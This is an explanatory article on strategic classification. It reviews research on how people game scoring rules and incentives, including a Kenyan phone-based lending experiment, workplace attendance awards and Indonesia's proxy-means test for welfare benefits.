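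Audits can therefore make it worthwhile to keep a predictive feature the bank would otherwise have to drop. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that audits are most valuable when a feature is informative, easy to fake and has a maximum value. If good borrowers are already at the maximum and everyone else can fake it for less than the loan is worth to them, any cutoff that lets in good borrowers lets in everyone. Without a maximum, the bank could set the cutoff just above the highest value the others would find worth faking, and good borrowers could still reach it because they start higher.

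Audits flag some honest applicants by mistake, so once the detection rate is high enough to deter faking, further checks only add to these mistakes. The paper also finds that a lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties. A planner who counts that harm would check more often and punish less.

However, audits detect false reports, not credentials that applicants have really earned. If the credential in the example is a proxy with no effect on repayment, stricter audits lead the applicant to spend 0.6 on earning it instead of 0.2 on inventing assets, but the applicant is no more likely to repay.

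## A phone app in Kenya: measuring how people respond to a rule

Most of the calculations so far assume that the decision maker knows what it costs people to change each feature, but a real bank would have to find out. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured these costs by paying people to change their behaviour in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. They used the results to build scoring rules, then tested the rules on people who wanted high scores.

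The experiment imitated digital lending, in which a phone app decides on small loans based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind, and some borrowers had learned to game the lenders. Bloomberg reported that one man used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in one day.

### Three kinds of weeks

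Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they gave out small payments instead. In 2019, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, surveyed them about their income and other traits, and gave them a short reasoning test. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as when they called and texted, which apps they opened and the battery level.

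In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did. In others, the researchers randomly chose one behaviour and a payment for it, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few of these payments were negative, so participants lost money for each call or text.

In the last weeks of the study, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as, say, high earners. The app scored them with a linear rule that used at most three behaviours, and the payment rose smoothly with the score. The researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary rule or one adjusted for gaming, and to a secret or disclosed version. Participants with the secret version learned only the trait being predicted. Those with the disclosed version also saw the weights and had a calculator that showed what different numbers of calls or texts would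 earn them.

### From payments to costs

As in the linear model, Björkegren and colleagues assume that costs grow with the square of the change. Raising a behaviour by *a* above its usual count costs ½*ca*², so someone who earns β each time raises it by β/*c*. Payments were assigned at random, so the people paid for texting were otherwise like everyone else on average. Dividing their extra texts by the payment per text therefore gives 1/*c*. This is the first of the university's two regressions, the one that shows how features respond to the rule.

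The table gives some of the estimated costs and what they imply.

| Behaviour | c, in US cents | Extra per week if each earns 1 cent | Cost of ten extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 | 2 cents |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 | 24 cents |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 | 56 cents |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 | $3.02 |

People can change their texting more easily than their calling, and they can make a call more easily than they can get someone else to make one. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability also finds it twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th.

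Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, although there is strong evidence that payments changed behaviour overall. In a direct comparison, paying one cent per text led to an estimated 25 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. The highest estimated costs are implausible as amounts of money. The estimate for lengthening one's average call by a second is about $15,500, which is best read as no measurable response.

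Paying people for one behaviour can also change another. When participants earned money for missed incoming calls, they sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. But nearly 8,000 person-weeks of payments were not enough to measure such cross-effects precisely. Only 5.4 per cent were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance alone would produce, and the researchers set all the cross-effects to zero. In the hiring example, though, a cross-effect (the entry C₁₂) determined whether rewarding open-source contributions led applicants to practise.

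### Building the response into the fit

An ordinary regression chooses the weights β and intercept α that best predict the trait y from people's usual behaviour x. The adjusted method uses the behaviour that the rule itself would bring about. It minimizes the average of

(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²

where C is the matrix of costs. This is the insurer's prediction risk for the case where responses never change the outcome.

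The adjustment matters because people respond differently. If everyone responded alike, the intercept would absorb the effect, as it did at the first university, and the adjusted weights would equal the ordinary ones. In the version of that university where half of the applicants could not respond and the other half had M = 2, the ordinary weight of 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.75, even with the best intercept. If the university keeps refitting, the weight settles at about 0.385 and the error at 0.614. The adjusted method gives a weight of 0.341 and an error of 0.605. Its weight is lower because it accounts for how a smaller weight would reduce the spread of test scores, while a refit treats the current spread as fixed.

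The gap between the two rules was much larger in the researchers' simulation. Once people responded, the ordinary rule had a squared error of about 4,200, compared with 6.9 for the adjusted rule. Refitting the ordinary rule to the latest data swung between bad rules without settling. Refitting it to all the data collected so far eventually brought the error down to 7.2, according to the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), so much of the benefit of anticipating people's responses came from avoiding the bad rules that refitting produced along the way.

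In Kenya, the ordinary rule for detecting high earners added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and deducted 0.40 for each text sent. The adjusted rule added 0.54 cents for each call, deducted only 0.11 for each text sent, and ignored texts received. It also deducted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, because evening texts were slightly harder for people to change.

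### The cost of disclosing a rule

A secret rule is harder to game, but people then don't know how an organisation is judging them. The experiment measured how much disclosing the rule reduces accuracy. The table shows the typical error across all the traits tested, calculated as the root mean squared gap between what participants received and what they should have received given their true traits.

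| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rules raised their error by 23 per cent, while disclosing the adjusted rules raised theirs by 11 per cent. An organisation that switched from secret ordinary rules to disclosed adjusted ones would see its error rise by only 9.3 per cent. The difference in error between the two kinds of disclosed rule is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), although for income alone it easily could be (p = 0.50).

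These percentages have changed as the researchers revised their analysis. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reported 23 per cent for ordinary rules and about 8 per cent for adjusted ones, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 17 and 6 per cent. In every version, the adjustment removes more than half of the loss from disclosure.

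The 23 per cent is probably higher than it would be for a typical rule. According to the appendix, the researchers chose which traits to test partly because the two methods gave clearly different rules for them. This criterion was not in their original plan, and they acknowledge that it favours traits whose rules are sensitive to gaming.

A further check excluded people whom the researchers had earlier paid for one of the behaviours in the rule. When disclosed, the adjusted rules still had a lower error than the ordinary rules, $4.11 compared with $4.68. But the ordinary rules now had a higher error when secret, $5.12, than when disclosed. The $5.12 figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of $0.45, so the check doesn't settle whether disclosure makes the ordinary rules less accurate.

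The rules were also weak predictors to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or in reasoning scores. The typical error of such a rule is only 1.5 per cent lower than the error from paying everyone the average. For these two traits, even a little gaming could make a rule less accurate than a flat payment, which nobody can game.

### Asking people instead of paying them

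Months of random payments are expensive, so the researchers also tried a survey. They asked 13 experts and 158 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to guess how Kenyans would respond. In one question, they said that a typical person sends 55 texts a week and asked how many that person would send if paid two cents for each.

The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. Respondents also greatly underestimated how much the costs differed between behaviours. Among seven behaviours that appeared in the rules for income or reasoning, the most costly to change was about 100 times as costly as the least costly in the experiment, but only 1.5 times as costly in the survey.

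Even so, the guesses were of some use. The researchers built rules from them and used the costs measured in the experiment to predict how those rules would do if disclosed. For income, the predicted error was $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for the rule based on the measured costs. For reasoning scores, the survey made no difference.

Dropping the half of behaviours that are easiest to change did even better for income, with a predicted error of $3.60. For reasoning scores it did slightly worse than the ordinary rule, because it discarded useful information. All these are predictions from the model, not results with real participants. They suggest that a decision maker may do fairly well if it knows roughly which features are easy to change. The appendix likewise suggests that knowing exactly how hard each behaviour is to change may not be essential, as long as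 a rule avoids the weights most open to gaming.

### Resisting gaming without knowing causes

The researchers recorded participants' incomes and reasoning scores at the start, so nothing participants later did with their phones could change them. Every causal coefficient was therefore zero, and a rule built on those coefficients would have paid everyone the same. The adjusted rule still rewarded calls, because they predicted income and were fairly hard to change. A rule can thus resist gaming even if it uses only proxies.

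The experiment measured only one of the two unknowns from the opening section, how the rule changes the features. The 2020 version of the study notes that its model leaves out behaviours that affect the outcome. If a lender used the method where such behaviours matter, the result could be harmful. Suppose saving regularly helps people repay and some people can easily start saving. The method would treat the new savings as gaming and put less weight on them, although the lender would benefit from encouraging people to save.

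Random payments could also help measure the other unknown. A lender could pay a random group of borrowers to save more and see whether they repay more often, much as researchers tracked real outcomes in the study of attendance awards in the next section. But the payments, like the university's scholarships, might not be a valid instrument, because borrowers could use the money itself to repay their loans.

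### Whether people find the best response

The adjusted method relies on people responding as the model predicts, and in Kenya they did so only roughly. When participants could see the weights, 75 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, though only 17 per cent were both in that direction and statistically significant. When the weights were secret, most changes were in the wrong direction. For example, people trying to look like high earners seem to have sent more texts even though the rule penalized texts.

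The model also overestimated how much people would game the ordinary rules. It predicted an error of $7.78 for these rules once disclosed, but the actual error was $4.64. For the adjusted rules, which gave people little reason to game them, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13.

The researchers tried to make the rules easy to understand. They limited each rule to three behaviours, and after focus groups struggled with decimals, they wrote "5 shillings for every 10 calls" instead of 0.5 per call. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested how well people respond to a rule they can see in full.

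They recruited 100 people online and asked each to advise a relative applying to college. An AI system would score the application, and a bar chart showed how much each part of the application counted. Participants divided ten hours of work among the parts. The first four hours spent on any part added 5 points each to its score, the next four added 2.5 each, and any further hours added 1 each. Participants saw either two or four parts, with either similar or very different weights.

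| Parts and weights | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two, similar | 27 | 21 |
| Four, similar | 25 | 14 |
| Two, different | 24 | 5 |
| Four, different | 24 | 1 |

When the weights differed, people typically gave too little time to the most important part. They gave it an average of 2.1 hours less than the best answer when there were two parts, and 4.1 hours less when there were four. With four different weights, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important part, where any time was wasted. Some also favoured the part with the lowest starting score, even when it counted no more than another.

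Ebrahimi and colleagues explain most of this by supposing that people see the weights as more equal than they are. For example, if a CV has a weight of 0.75 and a cover letter 0.25, the best plan is to spend eight hours on the CV and two on the letter. Someone who sees the weights as 0.6 and 0.4 will spend six hours on the CV and four on the letter, which is close to what participants did on average.

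However, this mistake reduces the applicant's gain in total score only slightly. The first plan adds 25 points and the second adds 23.75, which is 5 per cent less. The comparison between similar and different weights also exaggerates the effect of complexity. With two equal weights, three ways of dividing the time into whole hours are equally good, but with very different weights only one is best, so participants are less likely to choose a best division by chance. Participants were also giving hypothetical advice in a survey that took about five minutes, with no application of their own at stake.

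If people do see weights as more equal than they are, the insurer's method of testing one feature at a time becomes less reliable. People can't confuse the weights when a rule rewards only one feature, so their responses to such rules may not add up to their response to a rule that combines several. The same problem could affect the Kenyan estimates, which came from payments for single behaviours.

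### Who benefits from mistakes

A decision maker can gain when people are bad at gaming its rule, but Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that it can also lose. Suppose 100 job applicants start just below a firm's cutoff, responding changes nobody's true quality, and all of them would reach the cutoff if they understood the rule. Half of them misread it and fall short. If 30 of the 100 are qualified and mistakes are equally common among qualified and unqualified applicants, the firm avoids 35 bad hires and misses 15 good ones. If 70 are qualified, it avoids 15 bad hires and misses 35 good ones. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that accounts for people's mistakes when choosing its rule still does worse than it would if everyone responded perfectly.

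### Cutoffs and people who never respond

The Kenyan payments rose smoothly with the score, so every extra call earned something. Most lenders and employers make yes-or-no decisions instead. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that the usual model of behaviour, which the bank section used, works badly for these decisions. In that model, people do just enough to reach the cutoff or nothing at all, so scores should pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it.

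Real scores often look different. US credit scores from 2003 show no such pile or gap at 620, which was then a common cutoff for the best loans. However, lenders also used other cutoffs, which would blur the pattern. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores on New York's high school exams did pile up at the pass marks, but this was because teachers adjusted them during grading. The pile disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

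Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite the Kenyan experiment, in which responses varied widely even when participants could see the rule. This variation supports their view that people respond imperfectly, but the experiment can't show how people behave near a cutoff, because the Kenyan rules had none.

Their next objection is that retraining may never settle on a cutoff. Suppose, as in the bank section, that people with credit scores above 600 are more likely than not to repay, that applicants can add up to 100 points, and that doing so doesn't affect repayment. If a few applicants never respond to the rule, no cutoff is stable. When the cutoff is above 600, everyone just below it who responds has moved up, leaving only people who never respond. Most of them repay, so the bank lowers the cutoff to let them in. When the cutoff is 600, people who started lower move up to it and often default,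 so the bank raises it again. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this cycle occurs for any nonzero share of people who never respond, however small.

The usual model also makes decision makers too strict. If everyone in this example responds, the best cutoff is 700. If only half of applicants respond, with the same distribution of scores and chances of repayment as before, the best cutoff is 650, which misclassifies 19.9 per cent of applicants. A bank that assumes everyone responds will set the cutoff at 700, and one that assumes nobody responds will set it at 600. Both will misclassify 22.3 per cent, but at 700, good borrowers with scores between 600 and 700 have to spend effort to get a loan or go without one.

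Jagadeesan and colleagues define *social burden* as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. They prove that, under mild conditions, the usual model leads to the highest social burden of any model in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth to them and lowering the cutoff never hurts anyone's chances.

They propose a *noisy response* model instead, in which each person aims at a slightly wrong version of the rule. Some overshoot the cutoff and some fall short, so scores no longer pile up there, a rule that is at least locally stable always exists, and the best cutoff is less strict. A decision maker could estimate the size of people's errors and their costs by studying individuals before publishing any rule.

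The Kenyan results also suggest that variation between people matters more than their average response. When Björkegren and colleagues removed unexplained differences in gaming ability from their model, it ranked disclosed rules by accuracy no better than a model in which nobody responded.

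## Attendance awards and an asset survey: incentives placed on proxies

Unlike the researchers in Kenya, an employer who rewards punctuality hopes to change an outcome, the amount of work done. In 2011, one of five industrial laundries owned by a company in the American Midwest tried rewarding punctuality. The company's records cover both attendance and the amount of laundry each worker processed.

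### A monthly draw for punctual workers

According to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, workers qualified for the award if they went a month without an unexcused absence and never arrived more than five minutes late. At a plant-wide meeting, those who qualified put their names in a hat, and one of them won a $75 gift card. The chance of winning was about one in 15, so qualifying was worth about $5 a month, plus recognition in front of colleagues.

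Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016), in *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*, compared the change at this plant with the change at the other four, which had no award. This method, *difference-in-differences*, assumes that without the award, the plant would have changed as the others did. The table gives averages from the study's online appendix, which covers 33 workers at the award plant.

| | Award plant, before | Award plant, during | Other plants, before | Other plants, during |
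|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tardy | 7% | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Absent for a single day | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Efficiency index | 122.1 | 122.9 | 110.0 | 122.3 |

Tardiness fell by one percentage point at the award plant and rose by one point elsewhere, which suggests that the award reduced it by about two points. The improvement came from workers who had tended to be late before, and it lasted only while they could still win. One late arrival disqualified a worker for the rest of the month. Disqualified workers then became less punctual, as the usual model predicts for people who cannot reach a cutoff. Punctuality did not become a habit, though the managers may have hoped it would.

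Some workers also gamed the rules. A sick day did not count as an unexcused absence, so a worker who was running late could stay eligible by calling in sick. Workers became 50 per cent more likely to miss a single day without notice, according to *How to Demotivate Your Best Employees* (Samurai Leadership, 2013), a reprint of Dina Gerdeman's article about an early version of the study. If a tardy worker loses ten minutes of an eight-hour shift, the averages in the table imply that for every 100 shifts, the plant gained 20 minutes of work from reduced tardiness but lost 16 hours to extra single-day absences.

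Workers who had always been punctual could qualify without changing anything, so the model predicts no response from them. But those with above-average attendance before the award became 8 per cent less efficient at their daily laundry tasks, which the award did not cover. They also became less punctual in periods when they were ineligible. Workers told Larkin in interviews that they thought it unfair to honour people who had started coming on time only because of the award. Eight per cent of a shift is 38 minutes, so the plant lost as much time from one discouraged worker as from nearly eight colleagues who each arrived five minutes late.

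The award reduced daily productivity across the whole plant by 1.4 per cent, according to PsyPost's *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity* (2016). According to Gerdeman's article, the lost productivity cost almost $1,500 a month, about twenty times the value of the gift card.

The productivity estimate is less certain than the finding on tardiness. Average efficiency at the award plant hardly changed, so the estimated loss depends on the comparison with the other plants. Their average rose by 12 points, but the number of workers included in it fell from 174 to 99, and some of the rise may only reflect which workers remained. The raw comparison implies a loss of about 9 per cent, so the estimate of 1.4 per cent depends heavily on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences.

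Gubler and colleagues also reran their attendance analysis 100 times with randomly chosen treatment groups, and found significant effects about as often as chance would produce them. This check shows that the method rarely finds an effect where there is none. It can't rule out another change at the award plant at the same time, such as a new supervisor. Only one plant introduced the award, and it did so once, so the study covers a single change of rule.

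### What the award assumed

The managers' plan relied on two causal assumptions. One was that punctuality raises output, which is plausible in a laundry, where a late worker can leave people further down the line with nothing to do. The other was that the award would affect output only through punctuality. This was false, because the award also led to absences and discouraged some of the best workers.

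A university's admissions rule must meet the same condition to serve as an instrument. If the plant had ignored the condition and divided the change in productivity by the change in tardiness, it would have concluded that each percentage-point reduction in tardiness lowers productivity by about 0.7 per cent, and it might have encouraged people to come late. The study estimates the total effect of one award, much as the car insurer's experiments estimate the total effect of a pricing rule. It does not estimate the causal coefficient of punctuality, which may well be positive.

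Miller and colleagues cite the laundry in their introduction as an example of how hard it is to tell which incentives bring improvement. Under their definition, the award incentivized gaming, since the average outcome did not rise. But most of the lost output came from conscientious workers who were not trying to raise a score. The employer could have predicted their reaction from a causal graph only if the graph included workers' motivation as a variable, with an arrow to it from the award.

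Attendance can affect output. *Worker Absence and Productivity* studies teachers and finds that their absences lower productivity, and that short absences do more harm per day. Bringing in a substitute for a single day does more damage that day than replacing an average teacher with one of the very worst would. If laundries are similar, the award increased the kind of absence that does the most harm per day.

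*When Bonuses Backfire* (Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2023) reports a later experiment that avoided the problem of having only one plant. Apprentices in 232 shops of a retail chain were randomly assigned to a control group, a cash bonus for attendance or a bonus of extra time off. Neither bonus systematically reduced absence over the year, and the cash bonus raised it by about 50 per cent, or more than five days per apprentice.

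The linear model cannot produce this result, because in it a reward for a single feature never reduces that feature. According to the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, a survey found that apprentices with the cash bonus came to see absence as more acceptable. The effect was strongest among the newest recruits and continued after the bonus ended. The model assumes that a reward doesn't change how much people dislike each action, but here the bonus seems to have made apprentices less reluctant to stay at home by changing what they thought their employer expected.

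### Counting televisions in Indonesia

Governments also attach incentives to proxies when they decide who is poor. In countries where most people work informally, few households have tax records that show their income, so many governments use a *proxy-means test*. Officials go door to door recording what people own and what their houses are like, and a formula predicts each household's income from this information. Households with low predicted incomes receive benefits.

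Such a test works like a tax on possessions, since a family that buys a motorcycle may lose its benefits. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, cite an estimate that Indonesia's test would amount to a tax of about 15 per cent on consumption if households fully understood it. People have responded to such taxes before, boarding up windows when England and Scotland taxed them as a sign of wealth.

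A family can respond to the test in three ways:

- It can change the *report*, by hiding its television when the official calls.
- It can change the *proxy*, by not buying a television.
- It can change the *underlying condition*, by earning less.

Hiding a television, going without one and earning less all lower a family's predicted income, but their consequences differ. Hiding a television is almost no burden to the family, and it sends benefits to people who are better off than they seem. Going without one makes the family's life worse but leaves its income unchanged. Earning less actually makes the family poorer. Checks on the answers, like the bank's audits, would deal only with hiding.

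Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to add questions to the 2015 census of 25 million households, which the government used for the test. Households in randomly chosen provinces answered a question about whether they had a flat-screen television, and those in other provinces answered one about their number of rooms. A second pair of questions, on mobile-phone SIM cards and modern toilets, varied independently of the first. Households had reason to expect a new question to matter in future, because the government had repeated 26 of the 29 questions on possessions from its previous census.

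The government did not use the new answers to choose recipients, but households could not know this because the formula is secret. The experiment could therefore change what people believed about the rule without changing who received benefits.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items. About 11 per cent said they had a flat-screen television. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share was 1.7 percentage points lower, or about 15 per cent lower in relative terms. The other three questions had no detectable effect. A year later, the difference had disappeared.

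The effect on reported televisions is statistically strong when the researchers control for earlier differences between districts. Without those controls, it is significant on its own (p = 0.018) but not after correcting for testing four questions at once.

### Hidden or never bought

Banerjee and colleagues checked whether people had bought fewer televisions, using sales figures from a market research firm whose network covers 85 to 90 per cent of the market. Most owners bought their television years ago, so a few months of lower sales hardly change the number of owners. Sales would have had to fall by 61 per cent for ownership to fall by 15 per cent in six months. The researchers estimated that sales rose by about 5 per cent, and they could rule out a fall of more than about 4 per cent. They conclude that misreporting accounts for at least 96 per cent of the drop in reported ownership.

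The study thus found a temporary change in what people reported, but no sign that they stopped buying televisions. It does not support the expectation that the test would distort purchases as the window tax distorted houses.

The limit of 4 per cent may be too precise, however. The firm supplied sales only for four large groups of provinces, so any other difference in sales trends between the groups could affect the result. In two of the three versions of the analysis, asking about SIM cards appeared to raise television sales by about a fifth, which is unlikely to be a real effect. The analysis could therefore have missed a modest fall in sales, but not a fall of 61 per cent.

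The evidence on SIM cards themselves is weaker. Phone company records are consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a fifth in the year of the census. The researchers rely more on the survey, in which people reported about the same number of SIM cards whether or not the census had asked about them.

The experiment did not test whether anyone actually earned less to qualify. Banerjee and colleagues cite other research in which aid for the poor in developing countries did not greatly reduce how much people worked.

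### Why the responses were small

A model in which people choose the easiest way to change their score explains part of the pattern. Hiding a television under a sheet is easier than living without one. Banerjee and colleagues also calculated that, if the government did use the new questions, denying a television would raise many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Rooms and toilets are also hard to hide from a visitor. The researchers call this explanation speculative because they devised it after seeing the results.

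The model fits the number of people who lied less well. The national survey has no influence on benefits, and the agencies that choose recipients cannot see who gave which answers. People who knew this had no reason to lie. If everyone had believed that the survey affected benefits and seen no downside to lying, every owner would have denied having a television. About one owner in seven seems to have done so. Perhaps people differed in what they believed, or many disliked lying. The design cannot separate these explanations, and it cannot show how many people hid televisions from the census, because only half of the provinces had the question.

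False survey answers also matter to the government because it uses the survey to calculate poverty rates, and governments usually derive the formulas for such tests from survey data. If well-off families deny owning televisions, the households that report none will be richer on average than those that actually own none, and the next formula will treat a television as weaker evidence of income than it is.

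The absence of an effect on purchases is harder to compare with theory. The implied tax of 15 per cent comes from the whole test, which covers 34 characteristics of houses and possessions and was used in every province. The experiment measured only the effect of adding one more question. If the whole test discourages purchases, it does so in all provinces alike, and a comparison between provinces would miss the effect. The sales data also end in 2016, before the government began using the new list of recipients. Families who later lost benefits might have decided differently about what to own.

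Secrecy probably matters too. Banerjee and colleagues cite research showing that when shops posted a sales tax of about 7 per cent, shoppers responded to it much as theory predicts. Indonesian families could guess that a television would count against them, but they could not tell by how much, and nor could the Kenyans who faced a secret rule.

Simple rules are easier to act on. The charity GiveDirectly originally chose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof, so a family saving for a metal one could see that buying it would make them ineligible. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that such rules distort purchases more than complicated formulas do, and that governments may prefer complicated formulas for this reason. Testing that would require varying how much people know about the formula, as the experiment in Kenya did, and then tracking what they buy.
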